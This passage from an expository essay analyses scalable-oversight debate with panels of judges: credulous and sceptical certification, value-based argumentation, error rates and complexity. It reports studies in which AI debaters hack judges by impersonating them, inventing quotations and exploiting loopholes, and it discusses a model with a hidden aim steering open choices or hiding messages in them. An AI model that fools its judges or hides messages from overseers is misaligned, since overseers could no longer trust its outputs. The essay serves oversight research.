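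Soundness does not require a common argument. If J contains the correct judge, all three versions keep out false claims, because Bob can choose that judge and Alice has no argument for a false claim that wins before it. The stricter versions only make it harder for Alice to establish true claims. A developer who only needs a reliable verdict can therefore use the judge-by-judge reading, and ask for a common argument when people need to examine the reasoning together.

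The order matters in a similar way when debaters face different opponents. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a winning strategy against each dishonest Alice, but which one works may depend on how she plays. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a single honest strategy works for Bob against every dishonest Alice. They call this a much stronger guarantee and say that training towards it is more stable in practice.

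### Answering an objection on its own terms

In the software example, the sceptical standard certified neither verdict because the two judges who put reliability first upheld "do not release". Alice's reply to Bob, that delay is costly, did not move them because they care more about reliability than speed. Alice can win them over without changing their priorities if she adds a fourth argument:

- d: the update passed the reliability tests (value: reliability), which attacks b, Bob's argument that the update may break the service.

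Since b and d appeal to the same value, no judge can rank b's value above d's, and d's attack on b succeeds in all six rankings. Nothing attacks d, so every judge accepts it and rejects b. Rejecting b removes the only attack on a, Alice's argument for the release. All six judges now uphold "release", so both standards certify it and neither certifies "do not release". Alice also has a common argument, because every judge accepts the same three arguments, a, c and d.

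When J contains every ranking of the values, some judge ranks the value behind Bob's objection first. A reply that appeals to another value cannot defeat the objection for that judge. Under the sceptical standard, Alice therefore needs a reply that appeals to the same value, or a factual reply, which defeats its target under any ranking. She has to address the possible failure of the service, whereas the credulous standard already certified "release" without any answer to the judges who cared most about that risk.

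Bob can still respond that the tests did not cover peak traffic, which is another argument about reliability. This argument defeats d in all six rankings, and the judges return to their original four-to-two split. Alice then has to answer the new objection, perhaps by having the company test the update at peak traffic, so each exchange brings the debate closer to something the company can check.

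The six judges disagree only about values, so their agreement does not show that d is true. If the update never passed the tests and Bob fails to point this out, all six will still uphold "release". To protect against that mistake, J would also need a judge who knows that d is false.

### Reasonable doubt and reasonable rejection

Criminal courts use a similar standard when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ng, Wong and Low (1998), in *Resolving Conflicting Arguments under Uncertainties*, give an example with two knowledge bases, each a set of facts and rules. In one, a fingerprint on an object shows that the suspect is the murderer, while in the other it shows only that the suspect is either the murderer or the object's owner. If a court combined the two, it would follow the more definite rule and jail the suspect. Ng and colleagues call this the credulous view and consider it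 highly undesirable in law. On their sceptical view, the prosecution must first rule out that the suspect owns the object.

The defence's task is much like Bob's, since it only has to find one reasonable explanation that the prosecution cannot exclude. Membership of J corresponds to "reasonable" here, because a judge whom the developer can rule out cannot block the verdict. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free because they consider it worse to convict someone innocent. A developer has a similar reason to prefer the sceptical standard when acting on a false claim would do much more harm than failing to act on a true one.

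The moral philosopher Thomas Scanlon uses a related test for actions. In his theory, contractualism, an action is permissible if people can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. One person's objection can rule out an action, however many people benefit from it. But the objection has to be reasonable, which depends on how it compares with other people's objections to the alternatives.

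Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, consider a rule that accepts only the arguments that every person's own framework accepts, and conclude that it is often too conservative for moral decisions. In their example, a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or turn and scratch its bodywork. The pedestrian has a very strong reason to want the car to turn, and the owner has a weak reason against it. A rule that requires both to agree might support neither action, so Marcos-Vidal and colleagues compare the strength of the two reasons instead. The sceptical standard doesn't compare strength, so it could certify "turn" only if the developer first excluded from J any judge who puts the paintwork before the pedestrian's life. Most people would consider that exclusion reasonable.

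## How a debater can exploit the credulous standard

Under the credulous standard, a debater only has to convince one judge in J, and it can often choose which one. This does little harm if the certificate names the judge and people read that part. But if a developer rewards or acts on the verdict without considering which judge gave it, a debater can win whichever side of a question it likes, rely on a different judge for each step of an argument, or search for a judge who will believe something false.

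### Winning either side

In the software example, the credulous standard certifies both "release" and "do not release". If every certified verdict earns the same reward, Alice can pick a side for reasons of her own and then tailor her arguments to a judge who will accept that side.

Language models already adapt to the judge in this way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured the opinions of four models on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each model to choose a side to defend and described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model's opinion. One model had put duty above retribution, so its judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models changed sides much more often than they did without the description. The experiment does not show that changing sides helped them win, because the model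 that judged the debates did not play the character described. The debaters were also more persuasive when they defended their original opinions, so switching may hurt their chances.

When the standard certifies both answers to a question, the debater can choose either one. With 20 such questions, it can choose among more than a million combinations of certified answers. Pfau and Irving argue in *Unexploitable search* that when a task has many acceptable answers, an AI system with a hidden aim can keep choosing the ones that serve that aim, without any visible loss of quality. For example, when researchers ask which experiments to run, it could give sound advice every time but never mention the problems they had overlooked. It could also use its choices to store a hidden message, with 20 free yes-or-no choices storing 20 bits.

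Pfau and Irving propose a game to prevent this. Bob secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil", and Alice then produces an output without seeing the classifier. Bob wins if the classifier flags her output and he can produce an unflagged one that scores about as well. Otherwise, Alice wins. If Alice favours a particular output, Bob can flag it and offer another. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is therefore to choose at random among all the high-scoring outputs, so her choice cannot serve a hidden aim.

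The game guarantees only that at least half of Alice's outputs will be good, provided every bad output has a good one close to it with a similar score. A reader objected in the comments that the game could make even a well-behaved Alice worse, because Bob could flag the good outputs and push her towards the bad ones. The reply was that a random choice among high-scoring outputs would nearly always be harmless, so always behaving well would already be close to Alice's best strategy. Pfau and Irving say it is unclear whether the game still works with limited computing power.

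The sceptical standard stops Alice from choosing freely between a claim and its denial, provided that no judge upholds both. She still has a free choice in open-ended tasks. If every judge approves two versions of a program, she can submit the one with a security hole that none of them noticed.

### A different judge for each step

Suppose the case for releasing the update depends on three claims: the update works (p), it protects customers' data (q), and the company can reverse it if something goes wrong (r). Each of three judges rejects a different claim.

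| | p | q | r | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | no | no |

Each claim has the support of two of the three judges, but no judge accepts the whole case. If the developer certifies the claims one at a time under the credulous standard and then combines them, they reach a conclusion that all three judges reject. The case fails even the credulous standard if the developer asks about all of it at once.

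A recursive debate can go wrong in the same way. Alice divides her case into p, q and r, and Bob picks one to dispute. If judge 1 decides the debate, Bob picks p and wins. But if any judge may settle the last and narrowest question, Alice can answer each of Bob's choices with a judge who supports that claim. The two procedures differ in the order of "some judge" and "every step":

- certifying the whole: ∃ j ∀ s (j accepts step s);
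- certifying step by step: ∀ s ∃ j (j accepts step s).

To prevent the switch, the developer has to fix the judge before Bob chooses a step.

This is an extreme case of the discursive dilemma, a problem from judgment aggregation, which studies how to combine several people's yes-or-no opinions into one consistent set. The dilemma arises when a majority accepts each premise of an argument but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The gap between support for the premises and support for the conclusion can be larger in longer arguments. If an argument has 100 steps and each of 100 judges rejects a different one, every step has 99% support but no judge accepts the conclusion.

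Sceptical certificates do not have this problem. If every judge in J upholds p and every judge in J upholds q, then each judge upholds both claims and therefore upholds "p and q", so the sceptical standard certifies "p and q". Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of claims.

The proof fails for credulous certificates because one judge may uphold p and another q, as happens with "release" and "do not release". Jaśkowski's logic blocks this combination of p and q.

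The proof for the sceptical standard assumes that a judge who upholds two claims also upholds them together. This is true in the plain recursive protocol with a fixed and consistent judge. If Alice can win with p and can win with q, she can also win with "p and q", because Bob has to pick one of them to dispute. The assumption is less true of people, who may be almost sure of each step in a long argument and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. Even under the sceptical standard, a developer should therefore ask the judges about a long argument as a whole.

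### Finding the mistaken judge

The third kind of exploitation relies on error. Suppose n judges each accept a particular false claim with probability e, independently of one another. Then

- the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ;
- the chance that all of them accept it is eⁿ.

With five judges and an e of 10%, the credulous standard certifies the false claim 41% of the time and the sceptical standard 0.001% of the time. Adding judges raises the first figure and lowers the second.

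A debater can improve its chances further by trying several false claims. If it tries ten, and the judges' mistakes on one claim are independent of their mistakes on the others, the chance of getting at least one certified is 99.5% under the credulous standard but still only 0.01% under the sceptical standard.

These figures change considerably if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge still accepts 10% of false claims, but 5% of false claims fool all five judges and the rest of their mistakes are independent.

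| False claims the debater tries | Judges' mistakes | Credulous: at least one certified | Sceptical: at least one certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | independent | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | partly shared | 28% | 5% |
| 10 | partly shared | 96% | 40% |

Shared mistakes slightly reduce the risk under the credulous standard, because the judges' errors fall on fewer claims. Under the sceptical standard, they multiply the risk for a single claim by about 5,000. Requiring unanimity cannot bring that risk below 5%, even with a hundred more judges who have the same blind spot. The value of the sceptical standard therefore depends on how often real judges err together, which has to be measured.

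The same calculation shows a weakness in the sceptical standard when the claim is true. If each of five judges independently rejects 10% of true claims, 41% of true claims will not be certified under the sceptical standard. Bob can then look for the one judge who will make a mistake in his favour, as Alice does under the credulous standard.

### Training raises the error rate

So far, e has been a fixed number, but it can rise in training because the debater learns what the judge gets wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with two small language models that solved school maths problems. The only reward came from a judge, another language model that saw each solution but not the correct answer. There was no opposing debater.

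Wang trained the smaller model four times against one of the judges. On average, the share of its answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Another judge accepted nearly every answer by the end of training, when only 2% were correct. Even a fairly strong judge accepted a solution that correctly listed 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave their total as 31 rather than 41. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the training method itself could improve that model.

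The strongest of these judges accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start of training and about 47% late in training. If training raised the acceptance rate this much for five independent judges at once, the chance that at least one accepted a wrong answer would rise from 58% to 96%, and the chance that all five did would rise from 0.01% to about 2%. This is only an illustration, because Wang trained against one judge at a time, but it shows how quickly a calculation based on untrained debaters can become outdated.

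The judges who were worst at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start also tended to end up the most fooled. Under the credulous standard, a debater needs to fool only one such judge in J to get a wrong answer certified. A developer who adds a weak judge for variety therefore makes it easier for a debater to bypass all the others.

A debater has to come across a judge's flaw before exploiting it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One model began to exploit this flaw at step 150 of training, after about 300 unboxed answers had earned a reward. Another produced only five unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. A flaw can therefore go unused for a long time, but a credulous panel gives the debater more flaws to find, because a flaw in any member can be exploited.

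Mistaken rewards also differ in how widely they change a model's behaviour. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised that answer for that one question. The judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its rewards more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only three on new ones. When a grader rewarded long answers, the effect spread much further, and the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Accepting one false claim may therefore do limited damage in training, but a judge who can be won over by a style of argument may affect every later debate.

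### What an opponent can prevent

These experiments had no Bob to point out the mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference an opponent makes. They trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In one condition, the judge saw only Alice's solution, while in the other it also saw a short critique by Bob, whom the researchers trained at the same time to argue that Alice was wrong.

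Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments in which she impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded according to the correct answers.

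This is good evidence that debate can keep e down for a single judge, but Kenton and colleagues did not test a panel. The credulous standard would make Bob's task harder because he would have to stop Alice from convincing any member of the panel. They limited his critiques to 150 words, and if all the judges read one recorded debate, he would have to address every judge's weak points in that space.

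The word limit was necessary because Bob could fool the judge too. In early experiments without it, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although she also began to use capital letters and accusations. Under the sceptical standard, a single judge who fell for Bob's tactics would block a correct solution. The developer therefore has to limit both debaters, whichever standard the panel uses.

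### Scoring by the lowest member of a panel

Some recent training methods resemble the sceptical standard. They score each answer with several AI models, called reward models, and reward the answer according to its lowest score. If each reward model is treated as a judge that upholds answers scoring above a fixed threshold, every judge upholds an answer exactly when its lowest score is above the threshold, and at least one judge upholds it exactly when its highest score is.

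Using the average score is a middle option between using the highest and the lowest, but it can still be exploited because one very high score can make up for several low ones. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a model that trains on the average quickly finds answers that fool some of the reward models but not all of them. Using the lowest score removes the advantage of fooling only some of them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest score in a method that trains a model directly on people's choices between answers.

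In practice, ranking answers by their lowest score may find good ones no more often than ranking them by their average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared six scoring rules on 120 school maths problems. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, five judges scored them, and each rule selected one. The selected answer was correct 10.8% of the time using the lowest score and 10.0% using the average, a difference that could easily be chance. Using the best single judge, it was correct 7.5% of the time. The test was hard, since only 41% of the problems had any correct answer among the 32. It did not include ranking by the highest score, so it does not directly compare the sceptical standard with the credulous one.

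The lowest score can also become useless if the panel includes too many possible judges. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system for the worst case among many possible reward functions. Without limits on those functions, every action outside the existing data gets a terrible score from at least one of them. Strategies that include such actions then all look equally bad, so the worst case no longer separates good strategies from poor ones.

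A stricter scoring rule does not help against tricks that fool every judge on the panel, and training can find such tricks too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason step by step learned to write adversarial answers, which also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark judged by a language model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the judges on a varied panel may all favor long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated training against the same panel can expose such weaknesses. It recommends testing whether a trick that fools one judge also fools the others, instead of relying on agreement among the judges.

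Yue and Vance found a shared weakness of this kind in a panel of five judges that decided by majority vote. The judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Among 750 training questions, the model correctly answered twelve about such capitals, and the panel rejected ten or eleven of those answers. After training, the study's two models refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about such capitals that they had previously got right. They had not forgotten the answers. In a similar experiment with single judges, the models still gave the right capital at least 90% of the time when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Requiring unanimous approval would not have helped, because an answer that most of the panel rejects cannot have the support of all five judges.

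A developer cannot find shared errors by studying the judges' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove that the same scores are always compatible with different amounts of shared error. If five judges all give an answer eight out of ten, the answer may deserve an eight, or it may deserve a five, with every judge overrating it by three points. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as problems with known answers.

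## True verdicts that the sceptical standard refuses

Under the sceptical standard, any judge in J can block a claim, so one judge is enough to stop a false claim if that judge is good, or a true claim if that judge is mistaken. Widening J therefore protects soundness but reduces completeness. If, for every question, some judge in J is mistaken, an honest debater can't get anything certified.

### Errors that cover a whole topic

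Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised this problem in a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Irving's rule lets Bob overrule the human answers on at most a fraction ε of questions. Dai's analogy suggests that this can be a large concession even when ε is small. In the analogy, a halting oracle answers the leaf questions instead of a person. The oracle is an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a program T stops, and Alice needs the oracle because she cannot prove the answer. But the questions that bear on T are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can flag every one of them and replace the answers. Alice then loses even though the oracle was right.

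The same can happen with people. Suppose there are 10,000 topics with 100 equally likely questions each. An ε of 0.01% lets Bob flag 100 of the million questions, which is enough to cover one topic. The assumption behind the rule allows for this, because someone who is right on 99.99% of questions may still be wrong on every question about one topic. For each topic, J therefore contains a judge who gets every question wrong, so the sceptical standard can't certify a claim that depends on human answers about a single topic.

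Dai's argument assumes that Bob chooses his flags after seeing the question under debate, as he does in Irving's practical version. Making him choose beforehand would help Alice. With an ε of 1%, a dishonest Bob could flag every question in only 100 of the 10,000 topics. He could also flag one question in every topic, but that would defeat only arguments that fail if they lose a single answer. An honest Bob could in theory still flag all the human mistakes, since they make up at most a fraction ε of questions, but in practice he would have to find the mistakes on every topic before knowing which topic mattered. Irving already worries that his version requires Bob's saved copy to work out too much in advance.

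The result also depends on μ, the distribution of questions used to measure errors. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from the questions that trained debaters put to them. These may differ greatly because debaters could steer towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. A low error rate on normal questions would then give little protection. A developer can observe the debaters' questions, but using them as μ does not by itself answer Dai, because if μ combines thousands of debates, the questions in any one debate are still a tiny share of the total.

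Measuring errors within each debate would give Alice a better chance. If ε is the share of wrong answers allowed in one debate, as Chen and colleagues define it, an ε of 1% would let Bob change only one answer in 100. But the developer would then have to assume that people are at least 99% accurate in every debate, including debates on subjects they misunderstand. J would therefore exclude judges who are wrong about a whole topic. If the person really does misunderstand that topic, the right judge is among those excluded, and the protection against false claims is lost.

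### How large to make ε

Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε. Many of the questions a developer would want people to answer have no independent source of correct answers, so nobody can simply count the mistakes.

Irving gave two replies. One was to put more resources into judging a sample of questions, for example by giving a team of experts extra time, and compare the results with the usual answers. If the experts checked 300 questions drawn from μ and found no mistakes, the developer could be about 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes was below 1%. This is evidence about ε, but only about mistakes that more time and expertise can correct. If the experts make the same mistakes as the usual judges, the comparison misses them and the estimate is too low. The developer also has to know μ to draw the sample, which Irving admits is hard.

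Irving's other reply was to set ε according to what the system can still do. The developer picks a task, such as AI safety research, raises ε until the system stops making progress on it, then lowers ε a little. Irving calls this option "not amazing" in effect, though he expects developers to need it for many safety settings that reduce performance.

This method gives the developer as much protection as the task allows, which may not be enough. Suppose progress stops at an ε of 2%, so the developer chooses 1.5%. The soundness argument works if people are wrong on 1% of questions, because the correct judge then belongs to J, but it fails if they are wrong on 5%. The developer would choose 1.5% in either case, because raising ε until work stops measures only how many true claims the protocol loses, not how many false ones remain.

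A more detailed account of human error might ease the conflict. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that some of these causes produce random errors while others bias answers in a predictable direction. Irving's assumption allows any pattern of errors that fits within ε. A developer who knew which patterns were realistic could remove the others from J, so Alice would have fewer judges to satisfy.

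### Ninety-nine papers

Some claims can survive a lot of disagreement. In the earlier example from Li and colleagues, a claim stands if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. Suppose a judge has counted the papers in favour, and the set J of admissible judges includes everyone who would differ from this judge on at most five papers. J then has more than 75 million members.

If the first judge counts 66 papers in favour, even the least favourable member of J counts 61, which is still a majority, so all 75 million members uphold the claim. If the first judge counts 50, a member who differs on just one of those papers counts 49 and reaches the opposite verdict. The sceptical standard then certifies neither the claim nor its denial, even if the first judge's count was right.

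In general, the claim is certified if at least 55 papers favour it, and its denial is certified if no more than 44 do. Any count from 45 to 54 leaves the question undecided. If judges could differ on ten papers instead of five, this gap would double.

Alice can avoid some of the loss by making a weaker claim. With 50 papers in favour, every judge in J agrees that at least 45 papers support the conclusion, so the sceptical standard certifies that claim. This may be enough for a reader who only needs to know that the literature is close to evenly divided, but not for someone who must act on the majority view.

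The rule for combining the papers matters as much as the count. If the claim requires all 99 papers to support it, a single different answer defeats it, and the claim cannot be certified under this J however much evidence the papers contain. Long proofs have the same weakness. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody would then need to judge the mathematical steps, so the judges in J could no longer differ over them. It is still unknown whether most useful questions divide so neatly.

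### Two measures of fragility

Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues both exclude fragile arguments, and they use equivalent measures to do it. *Avoiding Obfuscation* calls its measure ρ-stability. Let z be the correct answers to Alice's subclaims, M the rule that turns the answers into a conclusion, and z′ a set of answers that may contain random errors. The step is ρ-stable if, for every δ > 0,

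Pr(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ δ for every i ⇒ Pr(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρδ.

If each answer has a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρδ of being wrong. The errors do not have to be independent. Suppose there are 50 papers in favour and exactly one of the 50 answers is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. Each answer then has only a 2% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ has to be at least 50. The July 2026 revision of the paper introduced this definition after three of its authors found that a mistake in the earlier definition undermined the main theorem.

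Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them changed. Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one answer have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

max Σ w(B), subject to Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain answer i, for every i.

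With 50 papers in favour, each of those papers is a sensitive block on its own and can have a weight of 1, so the total is 50. With 66 in favour, reversing the majority takes 17 changes, and spreading the weight evenly over all groups of 17 gives a total of 66/17, or just under 4. A high total means there are many separate places where an error could change the result. A step is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, measured at the correct answers, is at most ρ.

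### Why true but fragile arguments lose

In prover-estimator debate, Alice earns points for showing that one of Bob's probabilities is too high or too low, and she earns more when the error is larger. A dishonest Bob can therefore limit his losses by splitting one large falsehood into many small ones.

In a debate with a single round of subclaims and ρ set to 4, Alice earns 1/16 of a point, or about 0.06, if her claim is true and Bob is honest. But Bob could insist that the claim is false even though 50 papers support it. He could say that exactly one of the 50 doesn't really support it, but that he can't tell which. This story is consistent, and it gives each paper a 98% probability of supporting the claim. When Alice picks a paper and the judge confirms that it supports the claim, Bob is off by only two percentage points, so she earns 0.02. Bob therefore loses fewer points by lying than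 he would by being honest.

With 66 papers in favour, Bob would have to say that 17 of them fail. Each paper's probability would drop to about 74%, and Alice would earn about 0.26 by picking any of them, so Bob would do better by telling the truth.

The protocol cannot make an exception for Alice when her fragile argument is true. Suppose that one of the 50 papers fails to support the claim, and neither debater can find it. An honest Bob would give the same 98% estimates, and if Alice picked a paper at random, the judge would confirm it 49 times out of 50. These debates would look almost exactly like the ones in which her claim was true, so the protocol has to reject both. *Avoiding Obfuscation* describes this as erring on the side of safety, because an honest Bob can win against false arguments whether or not they are stable, while Alice needs stability only to establish true ones.

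A developer could raise ρ to 50 to admit the fragile argument. But an honest Alice would then earn only 1/2,500 of a point against an honest Bob, and training would need many more debates to distinguish honesty from dishonesty.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Alice with 50 papers loses as soon as Bob shows that her argument exceeds a sensitivity limit of 4. If she stays within the limit, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion. He has to understand her argument's structure, but doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If the argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, his chance of tracing an error through every level is at least 1/ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4, this minimum is 1 in 4 for one level, as in the two-thirds example, and 1 in 64 for three. Over about 190 three-level debates, he would have a 95% chance of catching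 the error at least once.

Li and colleagues also prove that a cleverer set of rules could not do much better. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and each leaf asks a different question. Any method that learns about human judgment only by asking questions, and gives the wrong result with probability at most δ, must ask at least

(1 − 2δ)ρᵈ

of them. With a 10% chance of error and one level of papers, that means at least 40 questions when 50 papers are in favour, but only four when 66 are. Three levels of arguments as fragile as the 50-paper case would need 100,000. The proof constructs a second set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but differs in places where the method is unlikely to look.

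### From false subclaims to different judges

That second set of answers resembles another judge, but both papers are about errors in subclaims. Applying their results to disagreement between judges is an inference, and it only partly works.

Extra checking can support a fragile argument if the human answers are correct. A judge could read all 50 papers, confirm each one and accept the claim. But if the admissible judges disagree about what one of the papers shows, asking them again does not help. Irving makes a related distinction in a comment on prover-estimator debate. He asks first whether every slightly altered version of the full computation would be safe, and then whether training produces one of those versions. Systematic human bias can cause a failure at the first step, before the debate protocol matters.

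The other difference is that low sensitivity does not guarantee agreement. Suppose a conclusion depends entirely on one question, such as whether studies of adults also apply to children. The conclusion's fractional block sensitivity is 1, the lowest possible value for a conclusion that can change at all, because Bob knows exactly where to look. But one judge who answers that question differently can still block the claim. A claim can survive every judge only if reversing it requires changing more answers than judges may differ on.

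| How the conclusion is reached | Changes needed to reverse it | Certified if judges may differ on five answers? | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority of 99 papers, 66 in favour | 17 | yes | 3.9 |
| majority of 99 papers, 55 in favour | 6 | yes | 9.2 |
| majority of 99 papers, 50 in favour | 1 | no | 50 |
| all 99 papers must agree, and all do | 1 | no | 99 |
| one question settles it | 1 | no | 1 |

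Li and colleagues note that the robustness Chen and colleagues require always limits sensitivity. For instance, if no five changes among 99 answers can reverse a conclusion, its sensitivity is at most 99/6, or 16.5. So an argument that every judge in this J upholds is also fairly easy for Bob to check, though judges may still disagree about an argument that is easy to check.

The last row of the table also matters for large bodies of evidence. A claim may have the support of 66 out of 99 papers and still depend on an earlier decision about which papers count. If one admissible judge would exclude all the studies of adults, that judge may never consider most of the 66. Alice then has to defend the earlier decision separately, or find evidence that supports her claim whichever papers the judges count.

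### What happens without a verdict

Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate returns no answer, instead of a false one, when an argument is unstable, and that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened with a large share of relevant questions. The harm from a missing answer depends on what the developer does next.

In the setting that Buhl and colleagues propose, little is lost by doing nothing. An AI system carries out research in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a paper that would have taken people one to two weeks. The developer then resets the data centre. If a mistaken judge blocks a good paper, the developer loses one run's work and can try again. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgments, which removes one common reason for admissible judges to disagree.

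The software company is in a different position because its update closes a security hole. If the sceptical standard certifies neither "release" nor "do not release", the hole stays open, just as it would under a verdict of "do not release". Suppose the company believes that the update has a 90% chance of working, that a faulty update would cost $200,000, and that leaving the hole open would cost $100,000 on average. Releasing the update then has an expected cost of $20,000, a fifth of the cost of waiting, so requiring every judge to agree before release would be the more dangerous policy.

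A developer can sometimes solve this by choosing which claim needs certification. Suppose an AI system monitors a chemical plant. If the operators stop the plant only when every judge upholds "the plant is unsafe", a single mistaken judge can keep a dangerous plant running. If they run it only when every judge upholds "the plant is safe", that judge can cause at most an unnecessary shutdown. By the duality between the two standards, requiring sceptical certification to run the plant is the same as accepting credulous certification to stop it, provided no judge abstains.

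This works only if stopping is safe. A hospital deciding whether to operate on a patient or wait may face serious risks either way, and calling one option the default does not make it safer. When the judges split in such a case, the best response may be a third action that limits the harm while people gather evidence. The software company could switch off the part of its service that contains the security hole, test the update, and return to the judges with the results.

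## How hard each standard is to check

In several well-studied cases, the sceptical standard is as hard to check as the credulous one, and sometimes it is easier. Ten values already give millions of rankings, and certifying a claim under the sceptical standard means establishing that the judges behind all of them agree. A developer using the credulous standard may have to search the same rankings for a single judge who upholds the claim.

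### Short proofs and short refutations

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them as the input grows. These classes matter here:

- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy adds questions with two layers, such as "is there an x that works for every y?" (Σ₂ᵖ) or "does every x have a y that works?" (Π₂ᵖ).
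- PSPACE, which limits memory instead of time, includes all the classes above.

A question is complete for a class if it is at least as hard as every other question in the class. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method answers the complete questions in any of these classes.

Suppose a computer can quickly work out any single judge's verdict. Credulous certification can then be proved briefly by naming one judge and an argument that wins before that judge. Sceptical certification has no short proof in general, because one judge's approval doesn't show that the others would approve. It can be refuted briefly, though, by naming a judge who rejects the claim. Credulous certification is therefore in NP and sceptical certification is in coNP.

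The same contrast appears with a panel of 100 people. Under the credulous standard, a developer can certify a claim as soon as one person upholds it, but has to ask all 100 before refusing it. The sceptical standard reverses this, so one rejection is enough to refuse the claim, but the developer has to ask all 100 before certifying it. Which standard takes more of the panel's time depends on how many claims are good.

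### Searching through rankings

Dunne and Bench-Capon prove in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* that subjective acceptance (by at least one audience) is NP-complete and objective acceptance (by every audience) is coNP-complete. Checking a single ranking takes time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks, so the difficulty comes from the number of rankings.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a dispute about values. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of a row of switches meets every condition on a list, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Each switch gets its own two values, "on" and "off", and four arguments that attack one another in a circle and alternate between those values. A judge accepts the two arguments whose value the judge ranks higher. Each condition becomes an argument that attacks a final argument,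 Φ, and the accepted switch arguments can defeat the conditions they satisfy. Some judge therefore accepts Φ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and each extra switch doubles the number.

For objective acceptance, Dunne and Bench-Capon add one argument that only Φ attacks. Every judge accepts the new argument exactly when no judge accepts Φ. So checking whether every judge accepts an argument is hard for the same reason as checking whether some judge does.

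Finding out which disagreement matters can be harder still. In the software example, judges accept Bob's argument that the update may break the service exactly when they rank reliability above speed. Dunne and Bench-Capon call such a pair of values critical, meaning that some judge with one order accepts the argument and no judge with the reverse order does. Testing for a critical pair is complete for DP, a class of questions that combine an NP question with a coNP question. A credulous certificate that names one full ranking is easy to check, but a label that gives only the priorities that matter may be much harder to establish.

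These results describe the worst case. Dunne and Bench-Capon point out that a particular legal case or political decision usually involves few audiences, even if it involves many values, so people can check each audience directly. People can also work out a judge's ranking by asking questions. A judge who accepts all three of the software company's original arguments, despite the attacks between them, must rank security first, reliability second and speed third.

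### Easy cases for both standards

The structure of a dispute can also make the search unnecessary. Kim and colleagues look at how many arguments share a value. If none do, as in the original software example, at least one judge accepts each argument because that judge puts its value first. Every judge accepts an argument only if no other argument attacks it. The developer can therefore see at once that the only argument all six judges accept is that delay is costly.

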